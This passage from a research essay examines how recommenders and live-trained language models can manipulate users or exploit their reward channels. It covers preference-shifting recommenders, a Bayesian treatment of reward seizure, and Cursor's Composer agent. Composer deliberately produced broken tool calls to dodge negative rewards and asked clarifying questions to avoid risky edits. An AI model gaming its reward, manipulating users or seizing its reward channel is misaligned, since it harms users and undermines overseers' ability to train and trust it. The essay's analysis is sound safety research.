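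Like the experiment they qualify, these models are limited because researchers wrote the rules for how users change. Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that opposing posts polarise people permanently, and they chose the size of the effect. Their result therefore concerns what long-horizon training does *if* users respond that way. Data from real platforms are needed to find out whether they do.

### Is a changed user a changed judge?

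Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that user tampering is not a kind of reward tampering. In their simulation, the reward function always gives 1 for a click, and every recorded click is real. The polarising posts change how likely the user is to click, which is part of the environment's *transition function*, the rule that determines what happens after each action.

The distinction matters because the known remedies for reward tampering work poorly for recommenders. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* describes two. One stops an agent from gaining by editing its reward function, which the recommender never does. The other guards against false inputs, but the user's clicks are real. Designers could put a reward file out of an agent's reach, but they can't do the same with the user who is the source of a recommender's reward, because the recommender's job is to serve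 her.

On the opposing view, a user whose clicks determine the reward acts as a judge, and changing the user is a way of corrupting the judge. *Causal Machine Learning* takes this view and calls the problem feedback tampering. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) expresses the idea mathematically by writing the reward for a step as $R_\theta(s,a,s')$, where $\theta$ is the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change $\theta$, and the same event may then produce a different reward.

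The main example is a man called Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. He rates the first showing at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each later showing at +100. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him if it looks at least three steps ahead, since −100 + 100 + 100 is more than the 0 it gets for leaving him alone. Before his conversion, Bob would want the system never to show him such content, even if he became a believer, but afterwards he would want it always to do so.

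Formally, we can treat Bob's state of mind as one more fact about the world, which makes his conversion an ordinary transition. Carroll, Foote and colleagues point out that this doesn't settle whether Bob should judge the system as he was before his conversion or as he is after it. We can't settle this from the numbers either, because they also fit cases where the influence seems welcome, such as piano lessons for a child who hates practising and later loves to play.

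If a program has edited the click counter, an engineer can get accurate counts again by restoring the code, but no repair to the log or the formula will bring back the old answers of a reader whom a recommender has polarised. Replacing clicks with a survey may not help much, because the polarised reader fills it in. The changed-judge view is right that user tampering can distort every measure that relies on the user, including those an operator would use to detect it.

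Kasirzadeh and Evans's classification is more useful for the question of reward seizure. The recommender that polarised its readers gained no control over the click counter and no way to keep engineers away from it. If the engineers rewarded something other than clicks, the next round of training would use the new reward.

### Predicting the change and charging for it

Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest using reinforcement learning for the parts of a recommender that represent other interests, such as those of content creators, but not for the part that represents the user. Other researchers have tried to keep the long time horizon and change the objective.

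In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues first try to predict a recommender's effects on users, since an operator ought to know these before deploying it. They trained a neural network on data that any platform has: the lists of items that users saw and the items they chose. The network estimates a user's current preferences from her history, and a fixed formula converts these into predicted choices. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers treat the predicted choice as the user's own, add it to her history, and repeat. After training on 7,500 simulated histories of ten steps each, the network predicted well how preferences would develop under a recommender that picked items at random.

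They then changed the recommender's training objective. The new score adds up how engaging an item is to three versions of the user: as she is now, as she was at the start, and as she would have become after seeing random items. A recommender that reshapes a user until she loves one kind of content scores well on the part that reflects her present tastes and badly on the other two.

| Recommender | By present tastes | By initial tastes | By tastes after random items | Sum |
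|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, ordinary objective | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, ordinary objective | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The ordinary long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but its users ended up choosing things that would not have appealed to them at the start. The penalty largely prevented this change in preferences. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but engagement fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. The penalised system also got less engagement than the ordinary myopic one, so a company would adopt it only if it cared about the measures in the other columns.

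The researchers produced the table using the simulation's true rules for how users change, which no platform has. When they trained the recommenders on the learned user model instead, the penalised policy still did much better, with a true sum of 15.52 against 3.36 for the unpenalised policy. The learned model ranked the two policies correctly, but it estimated the unpenalised policy's sum at 7.17, more than twice the true figure, which made that policy look much less harmful than it was.

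This simulation was also designed to reward manipulation. Users' choices were more predictable when they had certain tastes, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting users toward those tastes. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a set-up in which a system trained by reinforcement learning would act on this incentive.

### Ignoring one causal path

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to remove the recommender's incentive to change users, so that no penalty is needed. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. A person's political beliefs might be an example.

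A *path-specific objective* scores an action $a$ by the reward it would bring if the delicate part $Z$ had developed as it would have after some default action $\bar a$:

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a}$$

where $\pi$ is the policy for later steps. In the two-item example, the delicate part is whether the user is habituated. With an ordinary user's present state as the default, the objective gives B no credit for habituating her, so the recommender shows her A. If she becomes habituated in some other way, the recommender shows her B.

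Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate the idea with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1. The short route earns 10, but a man is standing in the way, and a standard agent pushes him into the river to get past. An agent that treats the man's position as delicate takes the long route. If that agent pushes him in through a random slip, it then takes the short route, and its objective gives it no reason to pull him out. A recommender built like this wouldn't radicalise a user to get clicks, but it would serve radical content to a user who had become radical for other reasons.

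They also tried the method on Krueger and colleagues' toy news site. They treated readers' interests as delicate but allowed the recommender to influence their loyalty, since a site may reasonably win loyalty through good service. The outer loop now ranked recommenders by how well they would have done if readers' interests hadn't responded to them. Over 100 runs, this slowed the drift in readers' interests without much loss of accuracy, and loyalty changed about as fast as before.

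The drift continued, though, because it was built into the simulation. Even a recommender that picked articles at random changed readers' interests, and an accurate one changed them faster. The method had weakened the selection for changed users but left the incidental drift in place.

Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method gives safety only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it rarely do harm. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable, since these already withstand pressure from many directions. They also describe a case where stability fails because the content that most interests a user, given her current views, would also radicalise her. A recommender would then radicalise her even without an incentive to do so.

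The objective is also hard to compute for real users. Beyond a single step, experiments can't in general identify the score, because it combines the effects of one action with the opinions that would have followed a different action. An operator therefore needs a model of the user, such as the one Carroll and colleagues trained, and errors in that model lead to errors in the score.

### Whose preferences should count

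A designer with a perfect user model would still have to choose which of a user's possible preferences to serve. Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight objectives, including some similar to the remedies above, and find a weakness in each.

Scoring a system by a person's initial preferences gives it no credit for changing them, but it can still change them as a side effect of satisfying them. In their example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life if he had it. A system that serves his present ambition will encourage him to write, and he will become unhappy with what it does for him. The same can happen if the system serves the preferences he would have had without it. Scoring by initial preferences can also trap people in those preferences. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the system learns his preferences, it will work to keep him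 believing them.

A designer could instead require that people's preferences develop exactly as they would have with no system. In most of the paper's examples, doing nothing is then the only acceptable policy. Carroll, Foote and colleagues also propose allowing influence only if every version of the user would prefer the result to having no system. For Bob, doing nothing is again the only acceptable policy, because his two selves want opposite things.

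Changing the horizon doesn't solve the problem either, because a longer horizon gives a recommender more reason to make some changes to its users and less reason to make others. Carroll, Foote and colleagues consider a user who can change only once, irreversibly and with no randomness. They prove that if the change raises the long-run average reward, as the user rates it at the time, a system with a long enough horizon will always cause it. But a short-horizon system keeps serving clickbait that a long-horizon one would drop, and they cite this as one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons.

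The more recent *Constructive Alignment* (2026) assumes that systems will influence people and proposes limits on how far they may shift a person's preferences. It caps both the total shift over a given period and the shift in any single step, each relative to a baseline policy. The two-item example shows why a per-step limit alone isn't enough. The bandit that explored B a tenth of the time would have stayed within a limit of two percentage points per step, yet it habituated most of its users in 100 steps.

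The choice of baseline largely determines what such caps permit. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues used random recommendations to approximate having no recommender, but in their simulation these also shifted users' tastes, towards the region opposite the one ordinary recommenders favoured. *Constructive Alignment* adds that culture and stage of development affect which baseline is appropriate. A teenager's tastes would change a lot under almost any policy, so a cap measured from her tastes when she signed up would be much stricter than one measured from what they would otherwise have become.

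## What deployed recommenders have been observed to do

Simulated readers change however researchers program them to, so claims about real platforms need evidence from real platforms. The best-known claim comes from Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019), which discusses social media algorithms that maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what she sees. Russell writes that the solution is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to learn what each user likes, as one would expect, because it is easier to find things that a predictable user will click on. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and that the algorithm learns to modify the user's mind to maximise its own reward. He lists a resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

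A system that maximises clicks gains from users who reliably click on something it can offer. If a user clicks on half of all left-wing posts and half of all right-wing ones, the system averages 0.5 clicks per post whichever kind it shows her. If she comes to click on 90% of one kind and 10% of the other, it can average 0.9 by showing her the kind she prefers. Predictability alone isn't enough, because a user who never clicks on anything is even more predictable but brings the system no clicks.

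Zach Groff quoted Russell's passage in a 2021 blog post, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* He accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do what Russell describes, but was surprised by the claim that this was already happening. He argued that making people more predictable is hard, so any gain from it would probably be lost in the noise or be tiny compared with the gain from showing people what they already want. He also distinguished changing people's preferences from giving them information. A viewer who discovers a YouTube channel and then watches more of its videos may have the same tastes as before.

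The two-item example shows when Groff's doubt is justified. Showing an ordinary user B instead of A costs 0.1 clicks at once. If B habituates her, she gives 0.3 more clicks at each later step, and on average 49.5 steps remain. If $p$ is the chance that one showing habituates her, the cost and the gain balance when

$$p\times0.3\times49.5=0.1$$

which gives a $p$ of about one in 150. The example assumed one in ten. At one in a thousand, a recommender would do better to ignore the effect and show A. But if the user stays for 1,000 steps and the objective counts all of them, break-even falls to about one in 1,500, and changing her pays again. So the disagreement depends on how strongly one recommendation affects a person, how long the effect lasts and how far ahead the objective looks.

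### Whether "intentionally" means anything here

Some replies to Groff were about the word "intentionally". One reader thought the interesting part of Russell's claim was that the algorithm radicalises people intentionally, so evidence that people become radical on YouTube wouldn't settle it. Another asked what it would mean for a current model to do anything intentionally, since it isn't clear that deployed models have goals. Training selects the model with the lowest loss, and this reader argued that if changing users is a good way to lower the loss, it doesn't matter whether the model intends it.

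A third reply dropped the word and asked why training produced this model rather than another, and whether changes in users were part of the reason. It proposed imagining that extreme political content didn't make people's views more predictable, and asking whether training would still have produced a model that recommends as much of it. Its guess was yes, because extreme content also gets clicks in the short term. This is a guess that the choice term explains the model's behaviour and the population term adds little.

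The test resembles Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of exploitation, which compares a policy with the one training would have produced if users couldn't change. The test makes sense for a program without a mind. A platform can't run it exactly, because it can't stop its users from changing, but it can approximate the test by training one version of the recommender that gets credit for users' later behaviour and another that doesn't.

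In a 2022 paper, Carroll, Russell and colleagues make a more limited claim than Russell did in his earlier book. They connect the direct incentive to manipulate users with systems trained over long horizons, so we need to know how many platforms run such systems.

### Facebook's notifications

One reader replied to Groff that Facebook had used *deep Q-learning*, which replaces the table in Q-learning with a neural network, to decide which notifications to send. Learning this had made the reader considerably more concerned, because deep Q-learning counts later rewards. It was unclear, though, whether a myopic bandit, which counts only immediate rewards, would have done just as well.

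Gauci, Conti and colleagues (2018), in *Horizon*, describe the system, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* calls theirs the clearest public account of the infrastructure that such systems need. Whenever Facebook could notify someone, for example about activity on her post, the network estimated the long-run value of sending the notification and of dropping it. The system sent it if

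$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(Q(\text{send})-Q(\text{drop}))}}\ge\text{threshold}$$

Suppose the threshold is 0.6. If the two values are 5.5 and 5.0, the left side is 0.62 and the system sends the notification. If they are 5.1 and 5.0, it is 0.52 and the system drops it. The reward counted the person's interactions and activity on Facebook, with a penalty for each notification.

Facebook retrained the network every day on data from people who had received its notifications, and added some random exploration. In an A/B test, the network at first performed about as well as the system it was meant to replace, then outperformed it as it learned from its own data. So by 2018 at least one large company was running a long-horizon, frequently updated learner on real people.

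A separate controller adjusted the threshold to keep the ratio of sent to dropped notifications close to the old system's. This presumably prevented the network from sending everyone more notifications to build a habit of opening the app. The controller mostly left the network to decide who got which notifications.

The reward channel was also unusual, because the log stored measurements of what happened after each decision rather than a reward. During training, a program computed the reward as a weighted sum of these measurements, using weights that an engineer had supplied. The engineer could change the weights and compute a new reward from the same log. The network output only one number for "send" and one for "drop", and no sequence of these numbers could change the weights.

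Gauci and colleagues also built a tool to check whether a problem suits reinforcement learning. It trains a model on the logs to predict the state and reward that follow each action. It then checks whether any feature both responds to the system's actions and helps predict reward. If no feature predicts reward, the problem reduces to a bandit problem. If some features predict reward but none of those responds to the system's actions, the formulation fails the check.

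Facebook's engineers were in effect looking for the path that a control incentive requires in Everitt and colleagues' causal diagrams, which runs from the system's action through some variable to its reward. They looked for it because long-horizon learning has little to offer without it. The variable could be a person's opinion or just the number of notifications they have received this week, but a problem that passes the check contains something that the system could increase its reward by changing.

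### YouTube's policy and the recommenders before it

According to *Optimized Recommender Systems with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Mahmood and Ricci had developed a long-horizon recommender for travel products by 2007 and compared it with a fixed policy online in 2009. In *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018) describe a larger one at YouTube that picks from millions of videos. They trained it with REINFORCE and gave each choice credit for the discounted sum of later rewards, based on signals such as clicks and watch time.

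The policy shared YouTube with other recommenders, many of which Chen and colleagues couldn't control, and it learned from their logged choices as well as its own. New data arrived at intervals of several hours, and the learner made many updates before the next version went live.

Learning from other systems' choices requires a correction. Chen and colleagues multiply each update by

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)}$$

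where $\pi_\theta$ is the new policy and $\beta$ is an estimate of how often the old mixture of recommenders made that choice. This is the same idea as dividing MSN's clicks by their logged probabilities. A full correction would also adjust for everything that the old recommenders showed afterwards, and for the different mix of user states that the new policy would meet. Chen and colleagues leave those factors out because they can make the estimates extremely noisy.

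The omission affects how much credit a video gets for changing its viewer. Suppose that the old recommenders always showed A after the first step. A showing of B at that step then gets credit for

$$0.4+99\times(0.1\times0.3+0.9\times0.5)=47.92$$

clicks, compared with 50 for A. Habituated users wanted more B, but the old recommenders never gave it to them, so the log makes habituation look like a loss. If the old recommenders did show B to habituated users, B's credit is the 52.87 from the earlier calculation, and training favours B.

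Training of this kind is therefore unlikely to produce an entirely new strategy of changing users first and profiting later, but it can strengthen such a strategy if existing recommenders already do the second part. YouTube's recommenders may well have done so, since any recommender that responds to viewing history will show people more of what they have started to like.

### What company papers and code show since 2025

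In 2023, Boutilier and colleagues considered most practical recommenders myopic, but Facebook's and YouTube's are probably exceptions. They were arguing for longer horizons, which gave them some reason to stress the problem, but as Google researchers they were also well placed to know. They were even more doubtful that platforms plan for whole ecosystems, for example by steering creators towards the content that would serve users best, and thought that few large platforms, if any, do this.

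As of July 2026, companies still typically trained the models that select candidate items on myopic objectives, such as predicting the next item a user will interact with, according to *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives a practical reason. A platform may want its users to be happy and to come back, but it has no good way to measure how much one post contributes to that, while it learns almost immediately whether a user engaged with the post.

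A system can use reinforcement learning and still be short-sighted. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a recommender from the Chinese video company Kuaishou whose training includes a reinforcement learning stage. In that stage, the system searches a group of candidate items for those that earn the highest reward from another model. Matveev and colleagues note that OneRec and a similar system, OxygenREC, thus learn to agree with a reward model instead of optimising long-term reward. In OneRec's tests, using the current version of the policy to propose candidates, instead of an earlier one, improved the reward model's scores, but the gain with live users was not very significant.

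X, formerly Twitter, has published code for its "For You" feed. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reports that X announced the release on 20 January 2026, ten days after Elon Musk promised to publish the code and repeat the release every four weeks. X may retrain the model more or less often than that. According to X's documentation, a neural network predicts the probabilities of engagement with each post, and a weighted combination of these gives the post's final score. The code that X (2026) released on 15 May still ranks posts with a network of this type. A score like this is based on the likely engagement with the post itself and has no separate term for how the post will change the reader.

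Matveev and colleagues, most of whom work at the Russian company VK, want recommenders to look further ahead. Their music recommender gets a reward of 1 for a like, plus up to 0.1 depending on how much of the track the listener hears. The discount factor is 0.9, so a like ten tracks later counts for about a third of a like now, and a like fifty tracks later for about half a percent. These discounted rewards are added up over one session, an unbroken run of recommended tracks. This objective would reward the system for putting a listener in a receptive mood, but not for changing what she wants to hear next month.

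One part of the design is closer to a planning agent. The recommender can use a learned model of the listener to simulate her responses to possible future tracks, foreseeing, for example, that she will tire of ballads, and then choose the track with the highest predicted return. Matveev and colleagues tested this only on stored data, where more simulation led to higher predicted returns. The model covers likes and listening but not servers, logs or engineers, so a system couldn't use it to discover that likes are stored in a file that someone could edit.

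The main designs differ a lot in how far ahead they look and how often they change, but all of them choose from a fixed kind of menu:

| System | What it can choose | What counts as reward | How it gets new data or weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSN front page | One of a few dozen articles | The next click | New model every five minutes |
| Facebook notifications | Send or drop | Later activity, minus a penalty for sending | Daily retraining |
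| YouTube's REINFORCE policy | Videos, from among millions | Later clicks and watch time, discounted | New data every several hours |
| Matveev and colleagues' music recommender | The next track | Likes and listening in the same session | Stored data only |

Language models that suggest code to programmers also learn from live users, and they have a much richer set of outputs.

### A feed that changed its users' politics

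*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) shows that a deployed feed can change people. It reports an experiment from the summer of 2023, when users of X could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. The researchers recruited active US users through the survey company YouGov, without X's involvement, randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The main sample has 4,965 people.

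About a quarter of them had been using the chronological feed before. Random assignment moved some of these people to the algorithmic feed and left the rest where they were:

| Users who began on the chronological feed | Stayed on it | Moved to the algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | 76.8% | 82.1% |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
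| Expressed anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% |
| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% |

The move shifted people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. That is about enough to take someone from the middle of the group to the 55th percentile. These figures compare people by the feed the researchers assigned them. About 85% said they used that feed most or all of the time, so the effect on those who actually switched could be somewhat larger, though Gauthier and colleagues found it very similar.

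By contrast, people who left the algorithmic feed held much the same political views as those who stayed on it. This agrees with a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, in which a chronological feed reduced engagement but had no detectable effect on political attitudes or polarisation.

Gauthier and colleagues say the difference arose because the algorithm changed whom people followed. Users who moved to the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists. Their chronological feeds would then have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than if they hadn't moved. People who turn the algorithm off keep the accounts it led them to follow. The explanation seems plausible, but the people who had chosen the chronological feed may also have differed from the others in ways the researchers couldn't observe.

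This is a lasting change in users, so it is hard to maintain that feeds only reflect what people already think. But it gives Russell's claim only limited support. The experiment found no significant effect on partisanship or on *affective polarisation*, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one. People's views moved in one direction, which isn't the same as moving to the extremes. The researchers didn't test whether users had become more predictable.

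The experiment also doesn't show that training favoured the algorithm *because* it changed people. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological one. The algorithm could have promoted conservative activists simply because their posts were likely to get an immediate response, and the change in users would then be a side effect. Staff decisions could have had the same result, and Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects depend on the platform owner's preferences.

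To show that training selected for the change in users, researchers would first have to show that the change makes users engage more. Users who moved to the algorithmic feed engaged 0.14 standard deviations more, but they were still on that feed at the time, so the gain may have come from a more engaging feed, a change in the users, or both. Researchers could separate these effects by putting both groups on the same feed afterwards. A platform would then have to compare versions of its recommender that differ only in whether training rewards later engagement. If the version rewarded for later engagement changed its users more, and in the direction that made them engage more, selection would be the natural explanation.

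Another experiment on X, which Gauthier and colleagues cite, illustrates why an effect on users isn't enough to show that training selected for it. Researchers used a browser extension to move posts with anti-democratic attitudes and partisan animosity up or down in people's feeds, and this influenced affective polarisation. The researchers had designed the reordering themselves, so no training process had selected it for its effect on users' later clicks.

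### How much the lack of tampering tells us

These experiments are about users rather than the reward channel, which is the subject of Cohen's argument. There seems to be no public case of a recommender that altered its own log or reward formula, but a company that discovered one would have little reason to announce it. The many years without a known case may therefore be weaker evidence against Cohen than they appear.

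Bayes' rule shows how much they should count. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that Cohen's argument is right. Let $S$ be the silence, the fact that nobody knows of a recommender that has done so. Then

$$P(H\mid S)=\frac{P(S\mid H)\,P(H)}{P(S\mid H)\,P(H)+P(S\mid \neg H)\,P(\neg H)}$$

Start with a prior of 0.5. If the argument is wrong, we should expect silence, so set $P(S\mid\neg H)$ to 1. If the argument is right, we should still expect silence from systems whose only actions are to pick articles, videos or notifications. They have no way to edit a log, and no model that would tell them the log exists. To be generous to the sceptic, allow a 1% chance that, if Cohen is right, some recommender would by now have found an unexpected route to its log and the public would have heard about it. That makes $P(S\mid H)$ equal to 0.99, and

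$$P(H\mid S)=\frac{0.99\times0.5}{0.99\times0.5+1\times0.5}\approx0.497$$

The prior has barely moved.

A sceptic could object that there have been thousands of recommenders, and that small pieces of evidence add up. If each of 1,000 recommenders were an independent test with a likelihood of 0.99, the combined likelihood would be $0.99^{1000}$, and the probability that Cohen is right would fall to about 0.00004. But the tests aren't independent. The recommenders all leave their logs alone for the same reason, which is that they have no action that would do anything else. Let $q$ be the chance that a recommender leaves its log alone in the unlikely case that such systems do have a route to it. For $n$ recommenders, the likelihood of silence if Cohen is right is then

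$$P(S_n\mid H)=0.99+0.01\,q^n$$

This never falls below 0.99, so the posterior stays above 0.497 no matter how large $n$ becomes. The number of users and the years of operation also make no difference.

Evidence that a recommender had tampered with its reward would also be less informative than it seems. Gradient pressure alone can teach a simple bandit to edit its counter, as in the earlier example, whether or not Cohen is right about advanced agents. Tampering would support his argument only if the recommender did it without ever having been rewarded for it, gave up reward for a while to gain control later, or tried to stop engineers from undoing the change.

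The prior would move much more after a test of the capable agent described earlier, which understands and can reach its reward channel but has never received reward for touching it, provided that the agent also cares about later reward. The probabilities below are rough guesses, and each row starts again from a prior of 0.5:

| Observation | Probability if Cohen is right | Probability if he is wrong | Posterior |
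|---|---|---|---|
| Recommenders that pick from a list never alter their logs | 0.99 | 1 | 0.50 |
| The capable agent leaves the channel alone, but expects people to catch it if it tampers | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| The capable agent leaves the channel alone, though it expects to get away with tampering | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.17 |
| The capable agent takes control of the channel and blocks repairs | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.94 |

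Different guesses will give different posteriors, but good behaviour should count for much more in the third row than in the second, where Cohen also predicts it. To get the stronger evidence, experimenters would have to give the agent an apparently safe opportunity to tamper, then check that it noticed the opportunity and believed it was real.

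## Language models trained on live user feedback

Some companies now train coding agents in the same loop as recommenders. They update the model on users' reactions and can release a new version within hours. Unlike a recommender, which can only choose from a list, a coding agent can write files and run commands. Cursor, the company behind the code-suggestion model discussed earlier, has published the clearest account of how this training works and how it goes wrong.

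### A reward for showing nothing

Cursor's Tab model runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves her cursor. Jain reports that it was handling over 400 million requests a day by September 2025. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Wrong suggestions are distracting, so the model also had to learn when to show nothing.

In Jain's simplified version of the reward, a suggestion earns 0.75 if the programmer accepts it and −0.25 if she rejects it, while showing nothing earns 0. If she would accept with probability $p$, a suggestion earns on average

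$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance earns −0.15. Below 25%, the model earns more by making no suggestion. The real formula also accounts for the suggestion's size and for further suggestions elsewhere in the code. Cursor leaves the model to learn when to make suggestions through training, and Jain presumes that it has learned some internal estimate of whether the chance exceeds 25%.

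The update formula is correct only for data from the version being trained, so Cursor releases a new version to users every 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the model had mainly learned not to make suggestions they would have rejected.

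The zero for silence did what its designers wanted. Cursor's larger model, Composer, found a zero that nobody had planned.

### Composer's five-hour loop

Composer is an agent that carries out whole programming tasks. Its tools let it read and edit files, run shell commands, and search the code and the web (Cursor Research Team, *Composer 2 Technical Report*, 2026). *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains it on live use. Software in the editor records how programmers respond to the current version. Cursor's servers turn billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards, and the training code adjusts all the model's weights. Engineers then test the new version and release it if it hasn't become noticeably worse. The cycle takes about five hours.

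In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, this training made the agent's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the code. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't give the size of the test or any margin of error, so it is hard to judge how reliable the two smaller gains are.

Most of Composer's training happens in simulated programming sessions, so a habit that shows up in live use may have started in simulation. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that live training can't create a model from scratch, because people won't use a bad model and so won't give it feedback. He said that Cursor looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad" about what the model produced, but he wouldn't disclose the reward signal in detail, so outsiders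 can't check whether it explains such a habit.

### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training lets a model exploit any step between user feedback and the update to its weights: how Cursor collects the data, converts them into a signal, and computes the reward. These steps are Composer's reward channel, and Cursor found two cases in which the model exploited them.

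In one case, Composer exploited a rule for cleaning the data. The agent often has to call a tool, and Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks that it was likely to fail, so those failures never earned a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls and counting them as negative examples.

In the other case, Composer avoided making edits. Part of its reward depends on the edits it makes, and bad edits lower the reward. Composer learned to avoid this penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Cursor wants it to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward function, which Cursor hasn't explained, the incentive to ask never reversed. Without a correction, the share of responses containing edits would have dropped steeply. Engineers noticed the trend through monitoring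 and changed the reward function.

The clarifying questions are a case of gaming a proxy, because the log was accurate but the formula didn't match what Cursor wanted. The broken calls affected the reward channel, because they determined which rewards the learner received. That makes them a mild form of reward tampering, and probably the closest that any publicly described system trained on live users has come to the behaviour in Cohen's argument. They are still far from that behaviour, because Composer produced an ordinary, if faulty, output that the filter handled badly, and didn't edit the log or the filter.

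### The arithmetic of a discarded sample

Composer didn't need a plan to end up with this habit. Suppose that success on a task earns +1 and failure earns −1. On a hard kind of task, where the agent succeeds 20% of the time, a real attempt earns on average

$$0.2\times1+0.8\times(-1)=-0.6$$

Training therefore makes real attempts less likely. Since the probabilities of all possible responses must add up to 1, other responses become more likely. Broken tool calls are among them because they are not penalized, even though they never earn a reward.

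To see the size of the effect, let $q$ be the probability of a real attempt and $1-q$ the probability of a broken call, with a single parameter $\theta$ such that $q=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. If $s$ is the chance of success and $b$ the reward for a broken call, the average policy-gradient update is

$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,q(1-q)\,\big[(2s-1)-b\big]$$

Discarding the broken calls has the same effect as setting $b=0$. Cursor's fix makes $b$ negative, say −1. The value in square brackets then changes as follows:

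| Chance of success | Broken calls discarded | Broken calls scored −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| 0.9 | +0.8 | +1.8 |

When Cursor discards broken calls, training pushes the model towards real attempts on easy tasks and away from them on hard ones. With the fix, a broken call always scores −1, so training pushes the model towards real attempts on both, because even a poor chance of success is better than a certain −1.

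Suppose the model initially makes broken calls 5% of the time on the hard tasks. With a step size of 1, it takes about 40 average updates for broken calls to reach 50%. If they start at 0.1%, it takes about 1,700. On the easy tasks, the same training makes broken calls rarer. The trained model will seem to weigh up its chances and give up when they are poor. It needs some way to tell hard tasks from easy ones, such as the size of the codebase or an internal estimate like the one Jain presumes Tab has, but it needs no information about the filter.

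When training penalises a model's usual responses, it raises the probability of the alternatives, including some the model has never tried. Training can therefore make tampering more likely before a system has ever tampered, though the increase is small if tampering is a rare response. This qualifies what seemed to follow from Turner's view of reward, that such a system gets no push towards tampering.

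Live feedback makes the problem worse. In simulation, Cursor can have the model try one task many times and score each attempt relative to the average for that task. If 12 of 16 attempts are valid and 3 of those succeed, the average reward of the valid attempts is −0.5, so each success counts as +1.5 and each of the 9 failures as −0.5. These scores add up to zero, so they give the model no net push away from trying. But a live user's request gives only one attempt, as an engineer from Fireworks, which helps run Composer's training, noted in the Sequoia Capital interview. A trainer could instead subtract the average reward across all tasks, but if that average were 0.4, training would favor broken calls on every task with a success rate below 70%. Scoring broken calls at −1 avoids this too, because the subtraction then lowers the scores of broken calls and valid attempts equally.

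Something similar can happen when developers discard answers for being too long. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* cites Du and colleagues, who found that leaving overlong answers out of training made a model's answers grow too quickly. With this filtering, a failed answer is penalized only if it stays within the length limit. The Cursor team saw no benefit from such filtering in small-scale tests and kept overlong answers in the training data.

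### What Cursor saw and how it described it

Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" that it could avoid a negative reward by "deliberately" producing a broken call. They describe it as "recognizing" that Cursor wouldn't punish it for code it didn't write. These words suggest a planning agent that understood how Cursor scored it.

The published evidence is about behaviour. Jackson and colleagues chart how often Composer made edits over time, which bears on the clarifying questions, but they give no figures for the broken calls. They don't quote any reasoning, in either case, in which Composer mentions the filter or the reward. The arithmetic above predicts both patterns without assuming that Composer understood what it was doing, so "deliberately" is an interpretation that the evidence doesn't require. Cursor's engineers may have seen more than they published, and a model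 that has learned from a lot of text about software could in principle guess that a training pipeline drops malformed data.

Timing could help separate the two explanations. If updates alone produced the habit, broken calls should have become more common gradually across versions and faded gradually after the fix. A model that understood the filter could start exploiting it as soon as it read a description of the rule, with no change to its weights, and stop as soon as it read that the rule had changed. Cursor could test for this with a frozen copy of Composer.

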